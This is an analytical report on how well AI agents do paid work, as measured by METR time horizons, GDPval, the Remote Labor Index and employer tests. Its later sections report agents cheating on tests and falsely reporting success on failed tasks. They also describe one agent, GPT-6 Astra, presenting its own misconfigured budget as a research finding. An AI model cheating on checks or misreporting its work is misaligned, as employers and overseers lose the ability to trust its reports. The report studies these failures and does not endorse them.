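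METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to do the same. If the horizon doubles every 131 days and the ratio between the two horizons stays as it was for Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 15 months after the 50% horizon does. That delay matters to a firm but hardly changes a ten-year forecast. However, many jobs need 99% reliability, which METR can't measure. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of broken ones could ruin the estimate.

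A model with a 50% success rate may still complete some tasks every time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm could already delegate the tasks on which it always succeeds, if the firm could recognise them.

### What a forecaster can use

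Kwa and colleagues forecast that if their results carry over to real software work, AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings of o3's 110-minute time horizon. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2029 if it doubled every seven months, in August 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in November 2026 if it doubled every 89 days.

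METR's tasks can't show whether any model reached the time horizon projected for November 2026, but they did show that progress was faster than the long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes a January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks of the forecast, and Mythos Preview passed 15 hours by May.

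The index still works at today's level of ability, and its scores can be converted into estimated time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the horizon in minutes as exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is a model's capability. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, it gives about three hours, close to METR's own estimates. For Fable 5.2, whose 174 points can only be converted roughly to the paper's units, it gives about 120 hours. However, they fitted the formula to models with horizons of a few hours at most, and nobody has enough long tasks to check it at 120 hours.

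The same problem affects the paper's forecast for October 2028, which is a capability of 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The formula converts a capability of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours. That is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks, so the 17 weeks in the forecast seem to be 168-hour weeks.

The index is better suited to questions about pace. It can support forecasts of how far next year's models will outperform this year's on benchmarks like the existing ones, and it could help detect early if progress speeds up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The index can't support forecasts of hours saved or output gained, because its calculation includes neither.

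A time horizon is expressed in hours, but multiplying it by a wage does not give the value of the labour an agent replaces, because the hours measure how hard a task is for a newcomer. The measure does support the expectation that agents will complete longer self-contained software tasks each year. To predict when they will take over a software engineer's week, a forecaster would also need to know how often they succeed at messy work in a familiar codebase, and whether that is reliable enough for the employer.

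## How well do agents do work that people are paid for?

Three benchmarks test how well agents produce the kinds of finished work that clients and employers pay for, such as a floor plan, a price quote or a legal memo. They are OpenAI's GDPval, APEX-Agents from the data company Mercor, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. When Brand and Burnham reviewed them in February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the RLI. By November, the best RLI score was 41.3%.

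| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, management consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Source of tasks | Experts devised them | Experts devised them, then made them harder for models | Finished freelance projects |
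| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result, blind, with a professional's | A language model checks it against a rubric | Experts decide whether a client would accept it |
| Best scores | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 2.5% (October 2025), 4% (February 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

For GDPval, OpenAI picked 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, choosing ones in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a quote from a price list, as an account manager at a medical equipment maker would. The quote must meet World Health Organization standards, which the agent has to find online. Graders compare the agent's file with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. They preferred GPT-5.2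 Pro's file in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in 14%, which together make up its score of 74%.

An agent can do well in such comparisons without satisfying a client, because two poor reports can tie, and an agent that wins most of the time may still make a ruinous mistake in the rest. The tasks are also becoming outdated. More than half rely on web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write now that the period is over.

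Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on which Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with an Elo rating of 1932. Elo ratings rank models by how often each beats the others. GDPval-AA doesn't include the professionals' work in its comparisons, so the rating doesn't show how often Fable 5 matches a professional.

APEX-Agents has shorter tasks but a messier setting. The agent works on a simulated office computer full of duplicate files, half-finished projects and files about other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also contain privacy laws from other places. About 90% of the tasks require a text answer.

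Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30% on APEX-Agents in February. This may understate how well agents would do ordinary work in a bank or law firm, because the benchmark's reviewers used language models to make the tasks harder. The harness may also have lowered the score, since many of its 79 tools only wrap Python packages that the model could have used directly.

The same model can do very well on one of these benchmarks and very badly on another. GPT-5.2 won or tied on 71% of GDPval tasks at a very high effort setting, but completed only 2.5% of RLI projects at medium effort. More effort is unlikely to close such a large gap. The kind of work is a more likely reason, since GDPval tasks mostly require documents, whereas RLI projects mostly require visual or audio work.

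### Where the Remote Labor Index gets its projects

Like Agents' Last Exam, the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) uses work that somebody has already finished. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They kept 43 after dropping categories that involve physical labour, take time to show results (such as search-engine optimisation) or produce work that an evaluator can't inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming).

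The researchers advertised a job in each category and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. These freelancers sold them old projects for an average of $41 each. Of the 550 projects collected, 240 passed review, covering 23 categories. The freelancers supplied 207 of these. The other 33 represent less common kinds of work and include some that the researchers found elsewhere online.

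Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's own deliverable. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and photorealistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. In another, the agent has to produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, with a recorded voiceover as the only input.

The freelancers also reported their hours and prices. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour, while the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Self-reported hours can be wrong, but Brand and Burnham are somewhat reassured by how well the hours track the prices.

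The projects lean towards multimedia because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result. Models are weaker at multimedia than at text. Mazeika and colleagues see the projects' breadth as a strength, since earlier agent benchmarks concentrated on programming, research and writing, which make up much less of the freelance market.

### What would a reasonable client accept?

Three evaluators independently compare the agent's files for each project with the brief and the professional's version. The agent passes if a majority judge that its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects the agent passes.

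Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics in early tests, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They also needed human evaluators, because judging a 3D model means opening it in the right software and looking around. The Center for AI Safety later built an automated judge, but it scored the newest AI models far too high.

The evaluators' standard is stricter than a client's in one way, because a client never sees a professional's version of the same job and might accept slightly worse work at a lower price. But the evaluators spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each project, and may have missed faults that a client could find while using the files for months.

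Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and call this high reliability. But agents failed nearly every project at launch. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline cases, which matter much more now that the best agent passes two projects in five. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliverables get more complex.

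They sorted the evaluators' written comments from roughly 400 evaluations at launch by type of failure:

- 45.6% of the deliverables were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes.
- 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes.
- 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.
- 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that looked different in each 3D view.

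Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. A person would notice most of them at a glance. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires watching, listening or playing. The few successes included creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and producing logos, written reports and interactive charts.

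The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that by July 2026 some of the faults were harder to spot. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but a close look revealed faults in the prongs that hold the stone. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with photorealistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was untextured and malformed. Such a failure can cost a client more than a missing file, because the client may not discover it until a builder needs the model.

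### From six projects to 99

The table lists the best-known results. Those up to July come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the last four from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects. (Mazeika and colleagues planned to score agents on the 230 private projects only, but the published rates fit a total of 240.)

| Agent | Date of result | Automation rate | Projects passed |
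|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
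| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, the figure Clark (2026) gives in *Import AI 464*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those 218. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% implies that it passed three of the 22.

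With 240 projects, the margin of error from chance alone is about five points either way for Fable 5's rate and about six for Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.5 are therefore too close to rank, but the rise to 41.3% is much too large to be due to chance. In February, Brand and Burnham thought it reasonable to expect the RLI to take the longest of the three benchmarks to saturate. Nine months later, the best RLI score was ten times as high.

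Fable 5.2 passed more than twice as many RLI projects as Fable 5.1. Better vision would help an agent check its own pictures and models, but it can't fully explain the gap. Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 73.4% and Fable 5.1 at 44.8% on Chartography, a test of reading charts by eye, yet Astra scored 71.0% on that test and passed only 50 RLI projects. Extra reasoning is an even weaker explanation, since Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort while the other models in Anthropic's table ran at their highest available settings.

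### Better models or better working conditions?

The conditions under which the agents ran also changed between October and July. Brand and Burnham point out that the in-house harnesses were poorly suited to the projects at launch.

| | Launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per project | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Maximum budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little of it installed in advance | More than 30 professional applications |
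| Harness | OpenHands or Scale AI's own desktop harness | Claude Code or Codex, with added mouse and screenshot tools |
| Critic agent | No | Yes |

Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a separate critic agent reviews it. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful, and reports that it helps agents get better results from a larger budget.

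More time and software probably did little by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five projects under the original conditions. The evaluators had already extended the time limit and installed more applications when they tested Opus 4.5, a newer model, and it passed nine. The newer model and the improved conditions together added only four projects.

In the July results, Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects and Fable 5 passed 38, both running in Claude Code with a critic. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times the budget because the model costs more per token and the Center wanted most runs to finish without reaching the limit. Most of the difference is therefore probably due to the model rather than the budget.

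The step from Opus 4.6, with ten projects, to Opus 4.8, with 20, is much harder to explain because the model, the harness, the critic and the budget may all have contributed. Running Opus 4.6 again under the July conditions would show how much of the difference is due to the model. With a cap of $50 per project, the agent would cost at most $12,000, and the evaluation would take about 137 hours (three evaluators per project, at 11.4 minutes each). That would be a modest amount of money and time to spend on checking a number that people quote as a measure of how fast AI is automating work.

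The split matters little to a client who wants a job done, since clients can also set up a critic, but it matters to forecasters. Evaluators can go from one hour to 24 only once, so a trend line through the first and latest scores may be too steep. The same doubt applies to the November results, because Anthropic's table doesn't list budgets or harnesses for the RLI.

### What does an accepted project cost?

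Suppose a client gives each job to an agent first, and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. Let *a* be the cost of running the agent, *c* the cost of checking its work, *p* the chance that the work is acceptable and *H* the freelancer's price. The expected cost is

*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

Trying the agent first saves money only if the cost per accepted project, (*a* + *c*) / *p*, is less than the freelancer's price, *H*.

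Leaving out the checking, and assuming that every run uses its whole budget, the July results give

- Fable 5: $150 / 0.158, or about $950;
- GPT-5.5: $50 / 0.0625, or $800;
- Opus 4.8: $50 / 0.083, or about $600.

At launch, a $30 cap per project and a 2.5% automation rate implied a cost of $1,200 per successful project. The cost for Opus 4.8 is slightly below the average freelance price of $633, although it passes about half as many projects as Fable 5. The launch figure and the costs for both models are far above the median freelance price of $200.

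These figures are upper bounds on the cost of running the agent. The Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that agents would not reach them on too many projects, so the average run cost less than the cap. If Fable 5 used half its budget on average, an accepted project would cost about $475 instead of $950.

But these figures leave out the cost of checking the work, so they are not an upper bound on the client's total cost. If checking costs $15 per attempt, the invented figure used earlier for Agents' Last Exam, it adds about $95 per accepted project for Fable 5 and $180 for Opus 4.8, because the client has to check twelve Opus deliverables for each one accepted. Checking a multi-file architectural project could easily take longer than the 15 minutes that $15 would buy.

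The average price of $633 may also be the wrong comparison, because agents at launch succeeded mainly on cheap jobs. The six projects that Manus passed had earned freelancers $1,720, or about $287 each. The six agents in the main results produced 25 accepted deliverables, with an average price of $231. An agent that passed 8.3% of projects at that average price would do $19 worth of work per attempt, so a run that cost $50 would lose money even before the cost of checking the work. Newer agents may succeed on more expensive projects, which would make the comparison with $633 fairer.

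Fable 5.2 could well have changed the result. If it had the same $150 cap per attempt as Fable 5, its 41.3% acceptance rate would mean a cost of at most about $365 per accepted project, or $400 if checking each attempt cost $15. Both figures are well below the average freelance price but above the median. The actual budget may have been different, and Anthropic charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

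Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, "autoflation", which is the percentage by which the total cost of all the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest agent or person who can do it acceptably. This assumes that the client knows in advance which projects an agent will get right.

Suppose ten projects cost $600 each, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt can complete one of them. The autoflation formula counts nine projects at $600 and one at $50, for a total of $5,450, a saving of about 9%. But a client who can't predict which project the agent will complete has to pay for ten attempts and nine freelancers. That costs $5,900, a saving of less than 2%, and checking the agent's work at $10 per attempt would eliminate that saving. Knowing which projects to give the agent can therefore save more than using a cheaper agent.

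The price of human work matters as much as the automation rate. The RLI's freelancers earn about $22 an hour, which is hard to undercut. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than a typical RLI project. If an agent succeeds on 30% of legal tasks worth $600 each, a firm breaks even when each attempt costs $180. Another lawyer would presumably check the work, and 15 minutes at $300 an hour uses up $75 of that. An agent that fails equally often at law and illustration could still pay for itself in law first.

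### Longer projects are not harder

The RLI records how long each project took a professional, so the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from it, as METR does for software tasks. The method didn't work because agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased.

Fable 5's 15.8% success rate corresponds to log-odds of −1.67. If *b*, the drop in log-odds per doubling of project length in METR's formula, is zero, the log-odds are −1.67 at every length, so the success rate never reaches 50% and there is no time horizon. If success rises with length, *b* is negative, and the formula gives the length above which the agent usually succeeds, whereas a time horizon should be the length below which it usually succeeds.

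A model's time horizon in one field can predict its results in another very badly. METR put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, and the median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. If the horizon had carried over, Opus 4.6 would have passed roughly half of the 240 projects, but it passed ten. METR measures human time differently, but the hours would have to be off by an enormous amount to explain the gap.

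The Center for AI Safety attributes the flat line to differences between kinds of work. Agents still can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, though these tasks may be quick for a skilled person. They can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

Length may still matter within each kind of work. In a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. Both findings can be true. Suppose agents pass 60% of short coding projects and 40% of long ones, and 10% of short animation projects and 5% of long ones. If coding makes up 20% of the short projects and 45% of the long ones, the overall pass rate is about 20% for short projects and 21% for long ones, even though agents do worse on long projects in both fields.

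There is also little evidence so far for a flat line. Opus 4.8 passed only 20 projects, which is about four per group if they are split into five groups by length. Fable 5.2's 99 successes would allow a much better test. The Center for AI Safety accepts that the pattern may change as models improve.

For now, task length is a poor basis for forecasting when agents will be able to do freelance work. If METR's trend passed 29 hours, the average length of an RLI project, that wouldn't mean agents could handle the average project. Length doesn't protect freelancers' work from automation either, since agents may learn to do a 60-hour set of product animations before they can reliably transcribe a song. It would be better to forecast each category of work separately, but the RLI has only about ten projects per category (240 projects in 23 categories).

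### Delegated tasks or automated jobs?

Brand and Burnham would expect agents that saturated all three benchmarks to change how people work, as coding agents have changed programming, but not to automate whole professions. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to agents and checking the results.

Their reasons concern how the tasks are designed. An agent gets a single brief and returns a single set of files, whereas real work often involves going back and forth with a client who is still working out what they want. GDPval and the RLI also supply only the information the task requires. In all three benchmarks, the tasks are separate from any wider business and its policies, strategy and unwritten habits, and removing confidential details may have simplified the data.

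The brief for an RLI project is more complete than the one a freelancer would have on the first day of a real project. The freelancer supplied it after finishing the job, and the researchers asked for whatever was missing. Part of what a client normally pays for is turning a request like "we'd like a nicer bathroom" into a list of measurements and preferences.

However, allowing only one attempt can also lower agents' scores. A real client could tell the agent that the ring's prongs look clumsy and get a better version an hour later, but the RLI records a rejection. Agents might therefore complete more projects than their automation rate suggests if clients spent more time giving feedback.

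Brand and Burnham's argument is strongest for salaried jobs, in which people deal with many projects, colleagues and systems at once. It is weaker for freelance work, where they acknowledge that a self-contained brief is more realistic. A staff designer who delegates illustrations to an agent still has other work to do, but a freelance illustrator may lose the whole commission if the client delegates it to an agent instead. Demand on Upwork is already shifting as AI use grows, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the platform.

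The RLI leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. A freelancer who lost every project of the kind in the benchmark could move towards this excluded work, but even a perfect score on the RLI wouldn't show how well agents would do it.

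## Does a high score carry over to work outside the benchmark?

An agent that passes 80% of a benchmark's tasks won't necessarily pass 80% of similar tasks at a firm. Researchers have tested this by having stricter judges assess agents' work, by writing new tasks of the same kind, and by giving agents the recurring work of a real office. The agents did worse than their benchmark scores suggested, usually by more than 20 percentage points where a direct comparison was possible.

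### Passing the tests and passing the review

SWE-bench counts a patch as successful if it passes hidden tests. In a real project, the patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. These patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people, though they may sometimes have guessed.

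The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. This probably reflects differences in taste more than bad code, since they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so acceptance on 34% of tasks becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points below. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

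Some of the rejected patches passed every test but didn't fix the reported problem, or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These code-quality faults are much less serious, because a maintainer can ask for a shorter function in one comment, while a bug that the tests missed may go unnoticed until users run into it. Newer models had more of the code-quality faults. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality.

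The agents had one attempt and no feedback, which put them at a disadvantage to human contributors, who usually revise their patches after a review. METR thinks that feedback and better prompting could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. This may have excluded valid patches, since OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests were too narrow, but when the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one.

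Other conditions helped the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a project would normally require them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found that poor test coverage was one reason agents' working code often couldn't be used as it was. The tasks were also smaller than the 18 in that earlier review, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

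METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by the tests | Time horizon, judged by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

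The exact horizon estimates are uncertain because SWE-bench tasks span too narrow a range of lengths to fit the curves well. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and later models may have closed some of the gap. The study's data don't clearly show whether the gap is narrowing. The maintainers' adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap was widening. But among models that set a record when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

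### New tasks in an old format

Mercor extended an open-source benchmark that has the same design as GDPval, adding new tasks in the same format. It ran five models on both the public tasks and its own.

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
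| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Scores may be lower on the new tasks because developers have fitted their models to the public tasks, by training either on those tasks or on many like them. If so, the new scores better indicate how a model would do in an office. Or the new tasks may be harder, in which case the old scores may have been accurate for the old level of difficulty.

Harder tasks should lower every model's score by a similar amount, but Fable 5 lost 13 points while the other four lost 23 to 27. This seems to favour the first explanation, since it suggests that at least nine points of the others' drop came from something other than difficulty. However, Fable 5's public score is oddly low. It is six points below Opus 4.8's, even though Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. If a quirk of the public tasks or their grading lowered its score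 from about 87%, then its drop on the new tasks would also be more than 20 points, and difficulty alone could explain all five results.

Mercor could separate the two explanations by running models that developers had trained before the public tasks came out. If those models also lost 25 points, that would mean the new tasks are harder, but if they lost only five, fitting would be the likely cause. Mercor's leaderboard includes no such models and no human scores. The company also sells data for training and evaluating AI, so it benefits if developers believe the public tasks are no longer useful. For now, the table is good evidence that a score in the mid-80s can fall by more than 20 points on new tasks in the same format, but it gives little evidence of the cause.

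### One employer's own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, judging the results by the standard it applies to people. It began in February with three tasks that the researcher Anson Ho chose, mostly from his own work, and agents failed all three (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

- Claude Code rebuilt the interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site ran, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original.
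- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from survey data. Ho gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, which fixed some problems, but others appeared, and he felt he would be better off rewriting the piece from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, part of a publishing job that takes Ho about two hours. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

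The article shows that feedback doesn't always fix a poor first attempt, but one article by an older model is weak evidence against METR's view that feedback would fix many rejected patches. Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for the publishing job.

In October, Hong and colleagues expanded this into the first of the Epoch Automation Reports. They tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 23 October 2026). The agents had to find the relevant context themselves, and the rubrics listed what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean it was fine to hand the task to an agent.

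Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Fable 5.1 cluttered a chart with far too much information, even after being shown many examples of Epoch AI's house style.

Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experiment like this could earn many rubric points for working code and clear writing, even though a manager who trusted the write-up would reach a false conclusion. So a rubric score of 65% doesn't mean that the agent has delivered 65% of the job's value, or that a person could finish the job in a third of the usual time.

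*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found a larger shortfall on open-ended research. Agents had to invent a training method that improved a model as much as a method from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best result was 15% of the published method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is demanding because it leaves out researchers whose ideas failed.

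For Epoch AI's second Automation Report, published on 17 November, Hong tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. This pass-or-fail result doesn't show how much, if at all, models have improved since October, because a model that rose from 65% to 90% of the rubric would still fail.

These reports resemble an employer's decision more closely than any benchmark does, but they cover only about 11 tasks at one small research organisation, which wrote its own rubrics. Human first drafts might also fail some rubric items, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches.

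Epoch AI also removes tasks that agents have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. If the benchmark had kept that task as its twelfth and the leaders had received full marks on it, their average would have been about 68%. As with Terminal-Bench, removing solved tasks can hide progress, so the number of tasks Epoch AI has dropped may turn out to be a better measure of automation than the score.

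### Why an AI judge overrates AI work

Human review is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an agent. This judge opens the AI's files and the professional's in the proper applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four older agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

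| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Of the index's 240 projects, the judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on about 43, while people accepted it on 15. Even if the judge's approvals included all 15 of those, about two-thirds of them were wrong. A firm that used this judge to check work before sending it to clients would mostly send work the clients would reject.

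The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging such a project is itself a hard task for an agent. For instance, to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture came from an image generator, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect its shape. Agents are still poor at using that kind of software. An agent that can't use it well enough to build the bathroom is also unlikely to notice that another agent hasn't built it.

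This weakness did little harm with the older agents, whose work was often visibly bad. Newer models produce work that looks right at first glance, so more of their faults show up only when a judge uses the software. The critic agents in the July tests may have made the problem worse, because the faults left after their reviews would tend to be ones that an AI reviewer misses. The researchers could test this by having people and the judge score the same model's work with and without a critic.

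The problem is probably smaller for documents, which a model can read directly. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. But the Remote Labor Index experiment shows that a model whose grades closely match people's on older agents can still be badly wrong about newer ones, and this applies to any benchmark that a model grades.

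### Would it work again tomorrow?

A firm that runs the same job every week needs an agent that succeeds every time, and two agents with similar pass rates can differ a lot in how consistently they succeed at the same task. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs, or 92%, and solved 20 tasks at least once.

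The other task therefore accounts for three of the five failures, so not giving the agent that task would have prevented most of them. The remaining two failures fell on one or two tasks, so Fable 5.1 solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks (86% to 90%) on all three attempts. If every run had independently had a 92% chance of success, we would expect it to solve only about 78% of the tasks all three times.

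OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Almost all of its failures therefore came on tasks that it could solve on other attempts, so a list of tasks to avoid wouldn't help much. If Astra had the same 88% chance on every task, it would get a weekly job right four weeks in a row only about 60% of the time.

A bad attempt can also do harm before anyone can try again. At one point in Ho's publishing test, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its made-up footnotes, to more than 10,000 subscribers.

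### Cheating and false reports of success

Some agents pass tests by breaking the rules. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or takes a forbidden action. It uses a language model to search transcripts for cheating, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, has looked for a related problem it calls solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information the test's designers did not mean it to have. NIST's examples include SWE-bench Verified.

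UK AISI did not specifically prompt any of the models to cheat. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but its search tool may have missed others, so its figures don't show how often a model cheats in general.

How often an agent cheats depends on how hard the task is and how easy cheating would be, so the cheating rate on one benchmark can't be subtracted from the score on another. But cheating does make a score overstate what an agent can do. Suppose an agent passes 60% of a benchmark but cheated on a third of those passes. It solved only 40% of the tasks, and its success rate would drop to about 40% on a job where the same trick is impossible. Where the trick is possible, the employer may be worse off, because the result looks finished and someone has to examine how the agent produced it.

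An agent can also fail a task and then report that it succeeded. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* uses private tasks to score agents on workflows that run across several business applications. Zapier sells automation software. In one analysis, Claude Opus wrongly reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 jobs but also reports success on 84% of the 30 it fails. The employer gets about 95 reports of success, of which 25 are false, and has to check all 95 to find them. If the agent reported every failure correctly, the employer could redo those 30 jobs and use the other 70 without checking them. The pass rate is 70% in both cases, but the employer saves far more labour in the second.

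### Rankings and levels

The Center for AI Safety's judge was wrong about how many projects the new models had completed, but it still placed both of them well above the older ones. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. Likewise, benchmark scores are better at showing which model is stronger than at showing how much of a firm's work a model can do.

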